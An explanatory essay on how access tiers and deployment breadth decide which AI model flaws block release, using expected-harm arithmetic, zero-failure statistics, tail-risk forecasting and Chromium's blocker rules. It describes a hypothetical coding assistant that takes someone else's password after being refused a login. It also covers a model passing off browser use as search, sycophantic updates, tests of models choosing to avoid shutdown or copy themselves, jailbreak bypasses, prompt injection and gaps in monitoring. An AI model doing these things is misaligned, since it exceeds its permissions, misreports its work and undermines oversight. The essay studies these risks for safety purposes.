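# How the breadth of access affects which AI model flaws must be fixed before release

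## Access tiers and blocking flaws

Deployment breadth is how widely people can use an AI model, counting both the number of users and the kind of access they have. It matters because developers nearly always find flaws when they test a model before release. Some fixes take months, some make the model worse at other things, and some flaws have no known fix. So developers have to decide which flaws must be fixed before release, and this depends partly on who will use the model and what it can do on their behalf.

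In a hypothetical case, a company is a week from launching a coding assistant when its testers find a flaw. In about one task in two thousand, the assistant is refused a login, searches the machine for someone else's password and uses it to continue. The company can fix the flaw, which means more training, perhaps a month's delay, and another round of tests in case the training broke something else. It can add a safeguard, which is a protection placed around the model or trained into it. In this case, the safeguard would be a filter that stops the assistant from opening files that hold passwords. The company can also launch to fewer people, or launch on schedule and describe the flaw in the documentation.

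Launching to fewer people is safer for many flaws, but it may be riskier for others. Suppose a model searches the user's machine for passwords. The narrowest launch is to the company's own engineers, whose machines hold passwords to live servers. The flaw cannot appear when someone chats with the same model in a phone app, because the model has no machine to search. Suppose instead that the model gives the wrong dose once in every two thousand questions about a common children's medicine. This flaw is more likely to cause harm in the app, because some of its ten million users will ask about the medicine, while four hundred engineers may never ask.

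### The tiers

An access tier is one of the levels at which a developer offers a model. The narrowest is internal use, by the company's own staff and automated systems. Next come trusted testers, outsiders the company picks and usually binds by contract. An API (application programming interface) lets software developers send requests to a model on the company's servers and use the replies in their own products. A consumer app, such as ChatGPT, lets people use the model through a text box. The broadest tier is downloadable weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough hardware can use this file to run the model without the developer. Two other terms can apply to more than one tier. General availability means release to anyone who signs up or pays, whether through an app or an API. Trusted access means access for vetted people or organisations, often with some safeguards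 removed.

Much of the writing on release uses a slightly different map. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the usual choice of "open or closed" with six levels:

- **Fully closed:** nobody outside the developer, or outside one team within it, can use the system.
- **Gradual or staged:** the developer releases it in steps over a set time.
- **Hosted:** people use the model through a simple interface on the developer's servers and can do little else with it.
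- **Cloud or API:** people can connect their own software, and sometimes fine-tune the model (train it a little further on their own data).
- **Downloadable:** people get the weights, but not everything that went into making them.
- **Fully open:** people get all of it, including training data and code.

Towards the open end, outsiders can study the system more thoroughly and the developer can control it less. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still takes this gradient as a starting point, but the gradient fits the password flaw badly. It includes staged release, which is more a schedule than a level, and it puts everything that happens inside the company at a single point, "fully closed". That was reasonable for a paper about what access outsiders should get, but it hides the tier where the coding assistant is most dangerous.

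The choice becomes permanent only when the weights can be downloaded. Nobody can recall or contain such models once they are out, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says they have "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that users can also remove the safeguards fairly easily. If the invented company published its assistant's weights and then released a repaired version a month later, the copies people had already downloaded would still have the flaw. A developer can also reach this tier by accident. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

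People cannot always use what a developer makes available. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) groups the factors that determine whether they can into resourcing (hardware and running costs), technical usability (interfaces, tools and the skill required) and utility (whether the model does what a person needs, for instance in that person's language). A closed model behind a text box can reach far more people than an open one. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it took at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 without servers. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, a 2025 talk by Solaiman, contrasts that model with ChatGPT, which people with no technical background use every day. One such user, who blew up a Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel on 1 January 2025, had worked on his plan with ChatGPT.

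The cost of running a model with published weights offers little protection. Other companies host Llama behind their own APIs, and by early 2025 a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 could run on a personal computer. A developer that publishes weights decides once to make the model available, and others then determine how accessible it is.

### What "breadth" mixes together

Breadth sounds like one quantity. It bundles at least five, which do not move together.

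The number of users affects exposure, which is how often a flaw could appear, but counting conversations or tasks usually measures exposure better than counting users. One firm running an automated agent day and night can create more occasions for a flaw to appear than a thousand people who each ask for a recipe once a week.

Risk depends on who the users are as well as how many there are, so a thousand vetted users pose a different risk from a thousand strangers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an arrangement in which the developer lets people use a model through an interface it controls, without giving them a copy. The developer can restrict who uses the model as well as what the model can do. For example, to keep its model from being used for medical diagnosis, it could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet applicants and turn away those who plan to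 diagnose people.

Permissions determine which files, code, networks and accounts a deployed model can reach and change, and so whether the password flaw can do any damage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) is a Google DeepMind team's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. It borrows a practice from computer security, treating the model as an untrusted insider and limiting its access accordingly.

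Monitoring varies just as much with the type of access. A developer can inspect the traffic through its own API, limit the number of requests and block accounts, but it cannot monitor a copy that runs on someone else's hardware. Scale also makes monitoring harder, because a popular service receives millions of queries a day, some in languages that few people are equipped to monitor.

The last factor is how quickly a developer can withdraw access. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how developers can block certain users, limit outputs per hour, switch off features, forbid particular uses, or shut the model down. Meta took down the public demo of its Galactica language model within three days of launch. Withdrawal gets harder once customers depend on a model. In one of the paper's scenarios, the company reimposes an hourly limit on everyone except pre-approved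 customers in fields such as emergency services and energy, where an interruption could do harm.

The table shows how the five usually combine. Individual companies differ.

| Tier | Number of users | Who they are | Permissions | Monitoring | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Up to thousands | Employees | Often the widest: company code, servers, passwords | As close as the company chooses | Minutes |
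| Trusted testers | Dozens to thousands | Vetted, under contract | Agreed with each partner | Close | Fast |
| API | Many businesses, plus their customers | Known customers, mostly unknown end users | Whatever the customer connects | Mostly automated | Fast to do, costly where products depend on it |
| Consumer app | Up to hundreds of millions | Anyone who signs up | Narrow in plain chat, wider for agents | Mostly automated | Fast to do, very visible |
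| Downloadable weights | Unknown | Unknown | Whatever the user grants | None on private hardware | Impossible |

### Three kinds of flaw

A misuse flaw is a weakness that lets a user obtain harmful help. For example, a model might refuse to write a program that steals bank logins, but write it in six pieces if the user asks for each piece separately. A misaligned action is a harmful or unauthorised act that the model takes without being asked to do harm, like the coding assistant's use of a stranger's password. A reliability flaw is a tendency to give wrong, flattering or otherwise harmful answers in ordinary use, such as the wrong dose of medicine.

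Shah and colleagues use nearly the same categories but define them by intent. In misuse the user is the adversary, in misalignment the AI is, and in a mistake nobody is. They also include structural risks, which arise between many people and systems and which no single developer could remove. Their definition of misalignment requires the system to cause harm "knowingly", on what they call a very expansive notion of knowing. A release team with a week left will struggle to establish what the assistant knew about the password, but it can check the logs to see what the assistant did. The definition above is therefore based only on the act.

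They also propose different remedies for each kind of risk. For misuse, their proposals include restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users. For misalignment, they want access control and monitoring of the system itself. They list staged deployment as a remedy for mistakes, but set that category aside because ordinary testing already makes severe harm from mistakes unlikely. That is reasonable when the threshold is significant harm to humanity, but it doesn't help with flaws well below that threshold. For example, any sensible company would delay a launch if its model would give wrong doses for ten thousand children, even though this would not threaten humanity.

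Roughly, the seriousness of misuse flaws depends most on who the users are, that of misaligned actions on what the model is permitted to do, and that of reliability flaws on how many people use it. Some cases involve more than one of these factors. For example, a stranger who hides instructions in a web page that an office assistant reads and obeys is misusing the model through someone else's permissions.

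### What makes a flaw blocking

A blocking flaw is a known defect that the developer must fix or contain before the model moves to a given access tier. Whether a flaw is blocking therefore depends on the tier. The password flaw might block internal use but not the phone app, while the wrong dose might block the phone app but not internal use. Containing a flaw can be enough even though it stays in the model. The filter on password files, for example, might let the launch go ahead.

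Some companies have policies that tie access to risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the safety framework of Naver, a South Korean firm. When Naver identifies a risk short of "high", it either opens the system to authorised users only or withholds it until more safeguards are in place, depending on the use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise treats a deployment decision as a choice of whether, how and under what conditions to release.

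Outsiders learn about these choices mainly from system cards, in which developers report a model's tests, known flaws and release reasoning. System cards grew out of model cards, a 2018 proposal for documenting single models. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the wider version, on the argument that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the two labels overlap heavily in practice. When a card lists a flaw as still present at launch, the company has judged that the flaw is not blocking for that tier. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues observe that developers rarely if ever share their release decision processes, so it is harder to find out how the company reached that judgement.

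### Staged release, from GPT-2 to the API

Staged release means widening access in steps and using each step to find problems before the next. The term comes from GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first declined to publish the full model for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) originally called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and a May update added the term "staged release". OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

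*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports that OpenAI gave four academic partners early access to the larger models during the nine months. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the output out of ten, and the scores rose from 6.07 for the May model to 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small size of the last increase as a reason to release the largest model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI went ahead with the release, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had looked for misuse largely by monitoring public forums, where it admitted that state-backed groups would be hard to spot. By then, outside researchers had also published a similar model, so there was less reason to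 withhold the largest one.

OpenAI staged the release by model size rather than by audience, which looks odd today. Anyone could download each version on the day it appeared, and no release could be reversed. OpenAI used the months between releases for study and to give the public time to grow warier of what it read, rather than to fix the model.

APIs let developers release a single model to a few customers first and to many later, and cut off any of them. When OpenAI (2020) offered the GPT-3 models through an API, it started with a private beta, reviewed each application before it went live, and argued that with an open release "access cannot be adjusted" if harmful uses emerge. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the practices that followed, including small user bases, pilot studies and rate limits. By then the company had stopped hundreds of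 actors from misusing GPT-3, some for purposes that had not featured prominently in its early risk assessments, such as promoting dubious medical products. OpenAI (2024) prefers the broader label "iterative deployment".

The older term "staged release" became looser over time. In April 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who launched the website AI Lab Watch that month, wrote in a post called *Staged release* that the term "has no precise definition" for models behind an API. It could mean first releasing a weaker version, releasing to few users, or releasing with some functions disabled, such as fine-tuning and plugins. These options affect breadth differently. Releasing to fewer users reduces exposure, while disabling plugins reduces permissions without changing the number of users.

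Stein-Perlman was lukewarm about staged release because most new models improved only slightly on the last, so there was little change to smooth out, and because a lab with good risk assessment and monitoring would hardly need it. The case for it would be stronger if labs did those things badly, which Stein-Perlman thought they already did, or if models came close to dangerous capabilities, which had not yet happened. A commenter added that staged release also implies not publishing weights immediately, which made it worth demanding of companies that published theirs immediately.

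By its own criteria, the 2024 argument now favours staging more than it did, because the capability condition has changed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings for dangerous capabilities, or that they could not rule this out. In June 2026, OpenAI said that the US government had asked it to stagger the release of its newest model, as the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported.

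A footnote to the post distinguishes "release", which requires users outside the lab, from "deployment", which includes use within it. A staged release therefore begins only when people outside the lab can use the model. By then, the coding assistant could have been running for months on the engineers' machines, where it could access their passwords.

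## How the number of users changes expected harm

A company can estimate what a flaw will cost at each access tier by multiplying four quantities:

expected harm = exposure × rate × severity × share not caught

Exposure is the number of conversations over some period, and the rate is the fraction of them in which the flaw appears. Severity is the average harm per appearance, in money or any other unit that the company can compare with the cost of a fix. The share not caught is the fraction of appearances that get past the safeguards. The idea is an old one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

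If a fix costs C, it pays for itself when the expected harm is larger than C, which happens when

rate > C / (exposure × severity × share not caught)

The right-hand side is the break-even rate, above which the fix is worth making. Exposure is in the denominator, so with ten times as many conversations, the break-even rate is ten times lower.

A hypothetical flaw appears once in a million conversations. If 400 engineers each start 50 conversations a day, they produce 20,000 a day, and the flaw appears about once every 50 days. In a public app with a billion conversations a day, it appears about 1,000 times a day. In this example, each appearance does $1,000 of harm, no safeguard catches it, a fix costs $200,000, and the flaw would otherwise stay in the model for 100 days.

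| | Engineers only | Public app |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in 100 days | 2 million | 100 billion |
| Appearances of the flaw | 2 | 100,000 |
| Expected harm | $2,000 | $100 million |
| Break-even rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 million |

The fix costs a hundred times as much as the harm it prevents for the engineers, but only one five-hundredth as much as the harm it prevents for the app.

Models with similar test scores can produce very different numbers of failures when many people use them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that accuracies of 99.9% and 99.999% both look close to perfect, but over a million queries they mean 1,000 failures and 10. In a footnote to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance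 of a harmful output, produce an average of one harmful output a day. The footnote also treats this average as the probability of at least one harmful output, but the two are approximately equal only when the average is far below one. Here the probability is about 63%, and some days will have two or three harmful outputs.

The share not caught is often the hardest of the four to estimate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 0.056% of the model's conversation turns would break the company's harassment policy, without accounting for any safeguards outside the model. Estimating harm from this rate therefore requires knowing how much those safeguards stop.

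OpenAI measured how much the monitor for its internal coding agents misses. On 21 real transcripts that staff had rated as serious, the monitor gave the same rating 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then deleted each type of misbehaviour in turn from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a flaw that nobody had foreseen. With these deletions, the monitor rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious. Human reviewers mainly read the cases with that rating. The share missed rose from about 2% to more than 50%, which raises expected harm as much as a twentyfold increase in users would. The monitor also reads transcripts after the agent has acted, so even a case it catches may already have done damage.

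### When one success is enough

The formula assumes that harm adds up, so that a thousand wrong doses are a thousand times as bad as one. This is a poor description of some misuse flaws. If one user finds a form of words that switches off a model's refusals and posts it online, everyone else can copy it, and the first success does most of the damage. What matters is then the chance that at least one person succeeds. If each of N users has an independent chance q of finding the bypass, all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

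1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 0.1% for 100 users, about 10% for 10,000, and 99.995% for a million. To keep the chance at or below 1%, the company would have to limit access to about 1,000 users.

Cutting the number of users from a million to 500,000 still leaves the chance at 99.3%, so a company that has already launched widely gains almost nothing by reducing access. Limiting access only helps when the number of users is well below 1/q, which is 100,000 here.

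Real users do not all have the same q, and most never try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the formula that gives each query its own probability, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…. Suppose that twenty people in a million each have a one-in-ten chance of finding the bypass and the rest have none. The chance that someone finds it is 88%, and a company that could identify and refuse those twenty would reduce it to zero without losing any other user. For flaws like this, vetting users can reduce the risk far more than capping their number.

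N counts attempts, not people. Angell and colleagues sent five small open models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around refusals. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. One person with a script can therefore add as much to N as thousands of casual users, and limiting requests per hour reduces N just as turning users away does.

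The wording of a question also affects the chance of a harmful answer. Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was below one in a million, but one ordinary paraphrase raised it to 19%. An estimate of q based only on the testers' own phrasing may therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands. The models in this experiment had no outside filters, so these percentages can't be applied to a commercial service, but the effects of repetition and rewording are not specific to small models.

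### When permissions matter more than users

The coding assistant's password flaw appears in one task in two thousand, so if the four hundred engineers give it 20,000 tasks a day, the flaw appears ten times a day. A billion conversations in the chat app produce no cases, because the model has no means of doing this harm there. A measure of exposure should therefore include only uses in which the model can do the harm.

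Severity varies just as widely. Misusing a password from an engineer's laptop might cost $10 million if it opens a customer database, while misusing one from a hobbyist's laptop might cost $100. The expected harm from one engineer would then equal that from 100,000 hobbyists who use the assistant equally often, so a company that ranked its tiers by number of users would put them in the wrong order.

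*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance of handling the next n tasks without failure. The usual calculation relies on another assumption, that the tasks are independent. This is reasonable when the software and its surroundings reset between tasks, but not when an agent keeps a memory or its tools make lasting changes. If the coding assistant saves a borrowed password in a settings file, it may use that password in every later task, so one failure could lead to a week of failures. An average failure rate per task does not show whether failures are linked in this way.

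### The objection that benefits grow too

More users also means more benefit, and if both grow at the same pace it is hard to see why breadth should change the decision. Let b be the average benefit of a conversation. Total benefit is exposure × b, so the ratio of harm to benefit is

(exposure × rate × severity × share not caught) / (exposure × b)

and exposure cancels. By this reasoning a model that is worth releasing to a thousand people is worth releasing to a billion, and a model too harmful for a billion is too harmful for a thousand. A company that keeps a medical assistant from ten million people because of one wrong dose in two thousand also withholds the other 1,999 answers.

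The algebra is correct, but it compares releasing the flawed model with never releasing anything. A company that can fix the flaw is choosing between releasing the model now and releasing a repaired version later. Most of the benefit arrives either way, so the company mainly has to weigh the harm avoided against the cost of the fix. Much of that cost, such as retraining the model and testing it again, is the same for a thousand users as for a billion.

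Some of it does grow with users, though. Each week of delay withholds the model from everyone who would have used it, and a fix can make the model less useful. OpenAI reported that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but that they can get in the way of harmless users, who can retry their prompts on a less capable model. If a fix costs a fixed sum F plus a small amount f for every conversation, and no safeguard catches the flaw, then

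break-even rate = F / (exposure × severity) + f / severity

As the number of users grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same. Suppose the $200,000 fix also makes each conversation worth a hundredth of a cent less. The second term is then 1 in 10 million, so the break-even rate for the public app settles near that figure instead of falling to 1 in 500 million. The company should still fix the one-in-a-million flaw, which is about ten times as common as the break-even rate. But a flaw that appeared once in 100 million conversations would no longer be worth fixing, however many people used the app. The objection is therefore partly right, because adding users cannot push the break-even rate below 1 in 10 million.

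Breadth also does not cancel when a company limits total harm instead of weighing it against benefit. A cost-benefit test permits any amount of harm as long as the benefit is larger, and people often reject this, especially when the victims are bystanders who gain nothing from the product. For this reason, rules for aircraft and medicines set limits on some harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives an example of such a goal, "no single failure shall cause loss of life". If a company accepts at most L uncaught appearances of a flaw a year, the flaw's tolerable rate is L / (exposure × share not caught), with exposure counted over the year. That rate falls with every added user and does not depend on b. Nobody has settled what L should be for advanced AI, and the same paper lists how to determine acceptable risk as an open problem.

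The cancellation also depends on the next million users resembling the first thousand. Trusted testers are mostly adults who know what they are testing, while a public launch brings in children, people in crisis and people who mean harm. The failure rate can change even if none of the new users is vulnerable or hostile, because failures tend to cluster on particular inputs. Kim and colleagues gave models many variants of the same school arithmetic problems. In a problem about a juggler's coloured balls, about 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. People whose questions never contained that fraction would have found the model nearly flawless. If wrong doses cluster in the same way on one brand of syrup, the failure rate depends on the share of users who ask about that brand.

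Expected harm also depends on how long the model stays in use. If the flaw appears in the app 1,000 times a day and the company takes three days to notice it and withdraw the model, the total is about 3,000. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can't withdraw the model, so the count has no end date. The benefits of published weights have no end date either, but the company loses the option to keep a model that turns out well and withdraw one that turns out badly.

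A smaller first release can also show whether a suspected flaw exists. Suppose a company thinks there is a one in ten chance that its new model has a flaw which appears once in 10,000 conversations, and expects to need a week to notice it. If the flaw exists, a full launch at ten million conversations a day would produce 7,000 appearances in that week, and a launch to 1% of users would produce 70. Given the one in ten chance that the flaw exists, starting small avoids 693 appearances on average. However, it makes 99% of users wait a week, and there is a nine in ten chance that the flaw they are being protected from doesn't exist. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how severe the flaw is and whether the small release would reveal it. Small tests can miss flaws. OpenAI's small tests of a GPT-4o update looked favourable, but the company withdrew the update in April 2025 because it flattered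 users.

### What a clean trial proves

If a company tests a model in n conversations and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of n conversations in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3.

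Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They credited the formula to Hanley and restricted it to series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, which is much less reassuring than "zero complications".

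To show that a flaw occurs in fewer than one in a million conversations, a developer needs three million conversations without it. The time needed to collect them depends on the tier's daily volume. The daily volumes below are invented, but the ratios between them are plausible.

| Tier | Conversations a day | Time to reach three million |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted testers | 5,000 | 600 days |
| Internal use | 20,000 | 150 days |
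| API | 10 million | About 7 hours |
| Consumer app | 1 billion | About 4 minutes |
| Downloadable weights | Unknown | Never, because the developer does not see them |

Three million clean conversations are also too few for the app, because a flaw that appears once in a million conversations would still appear there 1,000 times a day. To show that the flaw will appear less than once a day on average, the company would need three billion clean conversations, which would take three days of public use or about 411 years of use by the engineers. The narrow tiers are the safest places to look for a rare flaw, but testing there can hardly ever rule one out. The app provides the evidence much sooner because many more people use it, and all of them are exposed to the risk.

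The rule holds only if someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, tells reviewers to check claims of zero events by asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If a monitor misses half of all failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The conversations must also resemble the ones the company wants to know about, because three million conversations about code without a failure put no bound on how often the model gives wrong doses of children's medicine.

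Putting 3/n into the break-even formula can overstate expected harm, because 3/n is an upper bound and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later decisions, and recommends starting from everything already known about the likely rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining bounds compounds the overestimate. Suppose a company checks three million conversations for twenty kinds of flaw and finds none. Adding up twenty separate upper bounds of one in a million gives 1 in 50,000. But since none of the conversations contained any of the twenty flaws, the upper bound for the whole group is still one in a million. The company could spend a great deal on fixes because of that mistake.

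### Forecasting behaviours too rare to see

The rule of three uses only the fact that no harmful output appeared in testing. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to get more information from each test query. A query that the model refuses in one test might still produce a harmful answer once in ten thousand attempts, and they call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Queries that look equally safe in a single test can have very different elicitation probabilities, and the distribution of the highest ones gives information about queries nobody has tried yet.

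The researchers start with a few hundred test queries. For each one, they estimate the elicitation probability p and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the small values. They keep the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. The researchers extend the line to the fraction 1/n to estimate how dangerous the worst of n user queries is likely to be.

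The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 and, in a separate test, the chance of any harmful output among as many as 500,000. The longest forecasts extrapolated across about three orders of magnitude. Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

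The new method's average error for the worst query was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The simpler method also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. For a release decision, the rate of underestimation matters more than the average error, because an underestimate can lead a company to release something it should have fixed.

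The method did better on misaligned actions. The researchers wrote 100,000 different instructions of the kind businesses give a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest chance of a bad choice was off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does with a real server.

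Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and deployment queries from the same source, so they tested how risk grows with more users of the same kind. Unlike real attackers, their simulated attackers never learned from failure. The largest deployment they simulated was far smaller than a day's use of a popular app, so forecasting risk for a billion conversations would require assuming that the fitted line stays straight for several more orders of magnitude.

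Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% by brute force takes some ten million samples. They reduce this number by learning which inputs cause failures, sampling those more often, and then correcting for the imbalance. In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one arithmetic problem, this took 156 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues apply the same correction to the model's answers rather than its inputs. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its harmful answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Their method requires the model's weights, which outside auditors usually lack.

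In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model shows rare behaviour, using only prompts and the model's replies. They generate prompts at random, keep those with the worst results, look for similar prompts with still worse results, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give extremely long replies. But no real person writes prompts like theirs, and they warn readers not to treat the results as rates in actual use. A company could use the results to compare two models, but not as probabilities in the expected-harm formula.

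### Replaying real traffic before release

If a company already has a model in use, its users' recent messages are a better source of prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI uses them. The team takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. An automated grader then counts the bad replies. After launch, the team runs the same grader on real traffic and compares the results.

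OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a test of the replay method on about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its final forecasts after the launch but before any member had looked at the outcomes. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Where the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half between one model and the next, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Thirteen cases are too few to estimate either success rate precisely.

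For GPT-5.4, the replay was about as accurate overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The replay was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, and for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially. So it is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is also when a company most needs a forecast.

The worst error was for what the team calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. At a hypothetical billion replies a day, that would mean 352,000 cases a day instead of 17,000. An error of that size could easily put a flaw on the wrong side of its break-even rate. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay system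 and the live one. They estimated that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

The work also shows how much rates depend on who uses the model. When the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Rates for a single model also drifted from week to week, and for the typical category this drift was larger than the change from one model to the next. Updates that OpenAI made after launch may have caused some of the drift.

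Replay cannot detect very rare flaws. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A flaw just below that limit would appear nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages, or one day's traffic. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a replay of one million would probably miss. It would occur 100 times a day in the public app, while the four hundred engineers would wait more than a year for the first case. OpenAI therefore still relies on adversarial testing for rare and severe failures.

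Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. If the new model ran old tasks on live systems, it could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had a second model simulate the responses of files, servers and websites, with help from a copy of the code as it stood at the time. The simulations used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the second model had all its aids, another model could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used the method to estimate that the new model would misbehave slightly more often than GPT-5.4 in internal coding work, nearly always in minor ways. The monitor rated 0.01% of turns as serious for both models, which would be two serious cases a day at 20,000 turns a day.

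Even a convincing simulation doesn't measure how severe the harm would be. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar test for customer-service agents, in which any tool that could change something returns an invented reply, so the side effects aren't tested. The company could replay the coding assistant and count how often it tries someone else's password, but it would still have to work out what each password gives access to.

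## How other industries tie permitted flaws to exposure

Makers of browsers, aircraft and medicines also release products with flaws, and each industry has written rules on how serious or common a flaw may be. Few of these rules simply demand fewer flaws as the number of users grows.

### Chromium's release labels

Chromium is the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Its developers release each version through the Dev, Beta and Stable channels, each with a larger audience than the last. Stable is the ordinary public release. Chromium's *Release Blockers* defines a bug label for each channel. A bug labeled ReleaseBlock-Dev keeps a version out of all three channels, ReleaseBlock-Beta allows the version into Dev only, and ReleaseBlock-Stable allows it into Dev and Beta.

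The right label depends on how badly the bug affects a user who meets it and on what share of users will meet it. In Chromium's matrix, each cell gives the narrowest channel that the bug blocks:

| Share of users affected | Low severity | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | None | None | Stable | Dev |
| 5–35% | None | Stable | Beta | Dev |
| 35–75% | Stable | Beta | Beta | Dev |
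| Over 75% | Stable | Beta | Dev | Dev |

A bug that stops videos from playing counts as high severity. It blocks only the Stable channel if it affects 3% of users, but blocks every channel if it affects 80%. A critical bug, such as one that leaks or loses users' data, blocks every channel however few people it affects. In the expected-harm formula, by contrast, a small enough exposure can offset any severity.

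Chromium also asks engineers to rate a bug more harshly if the change that caused it has not yet reached many people, because the bug may be the "tip of an iceberg", and more leniently if it was on everyone's Stable browser for weeks or months before anyone noticed. The harsher rating for new changes makes sense for AI models too. Leniency is riskier for AI models, because a parent who gets the wrong dose from a chatbot may never find out, whereas people notice when a video won't play.

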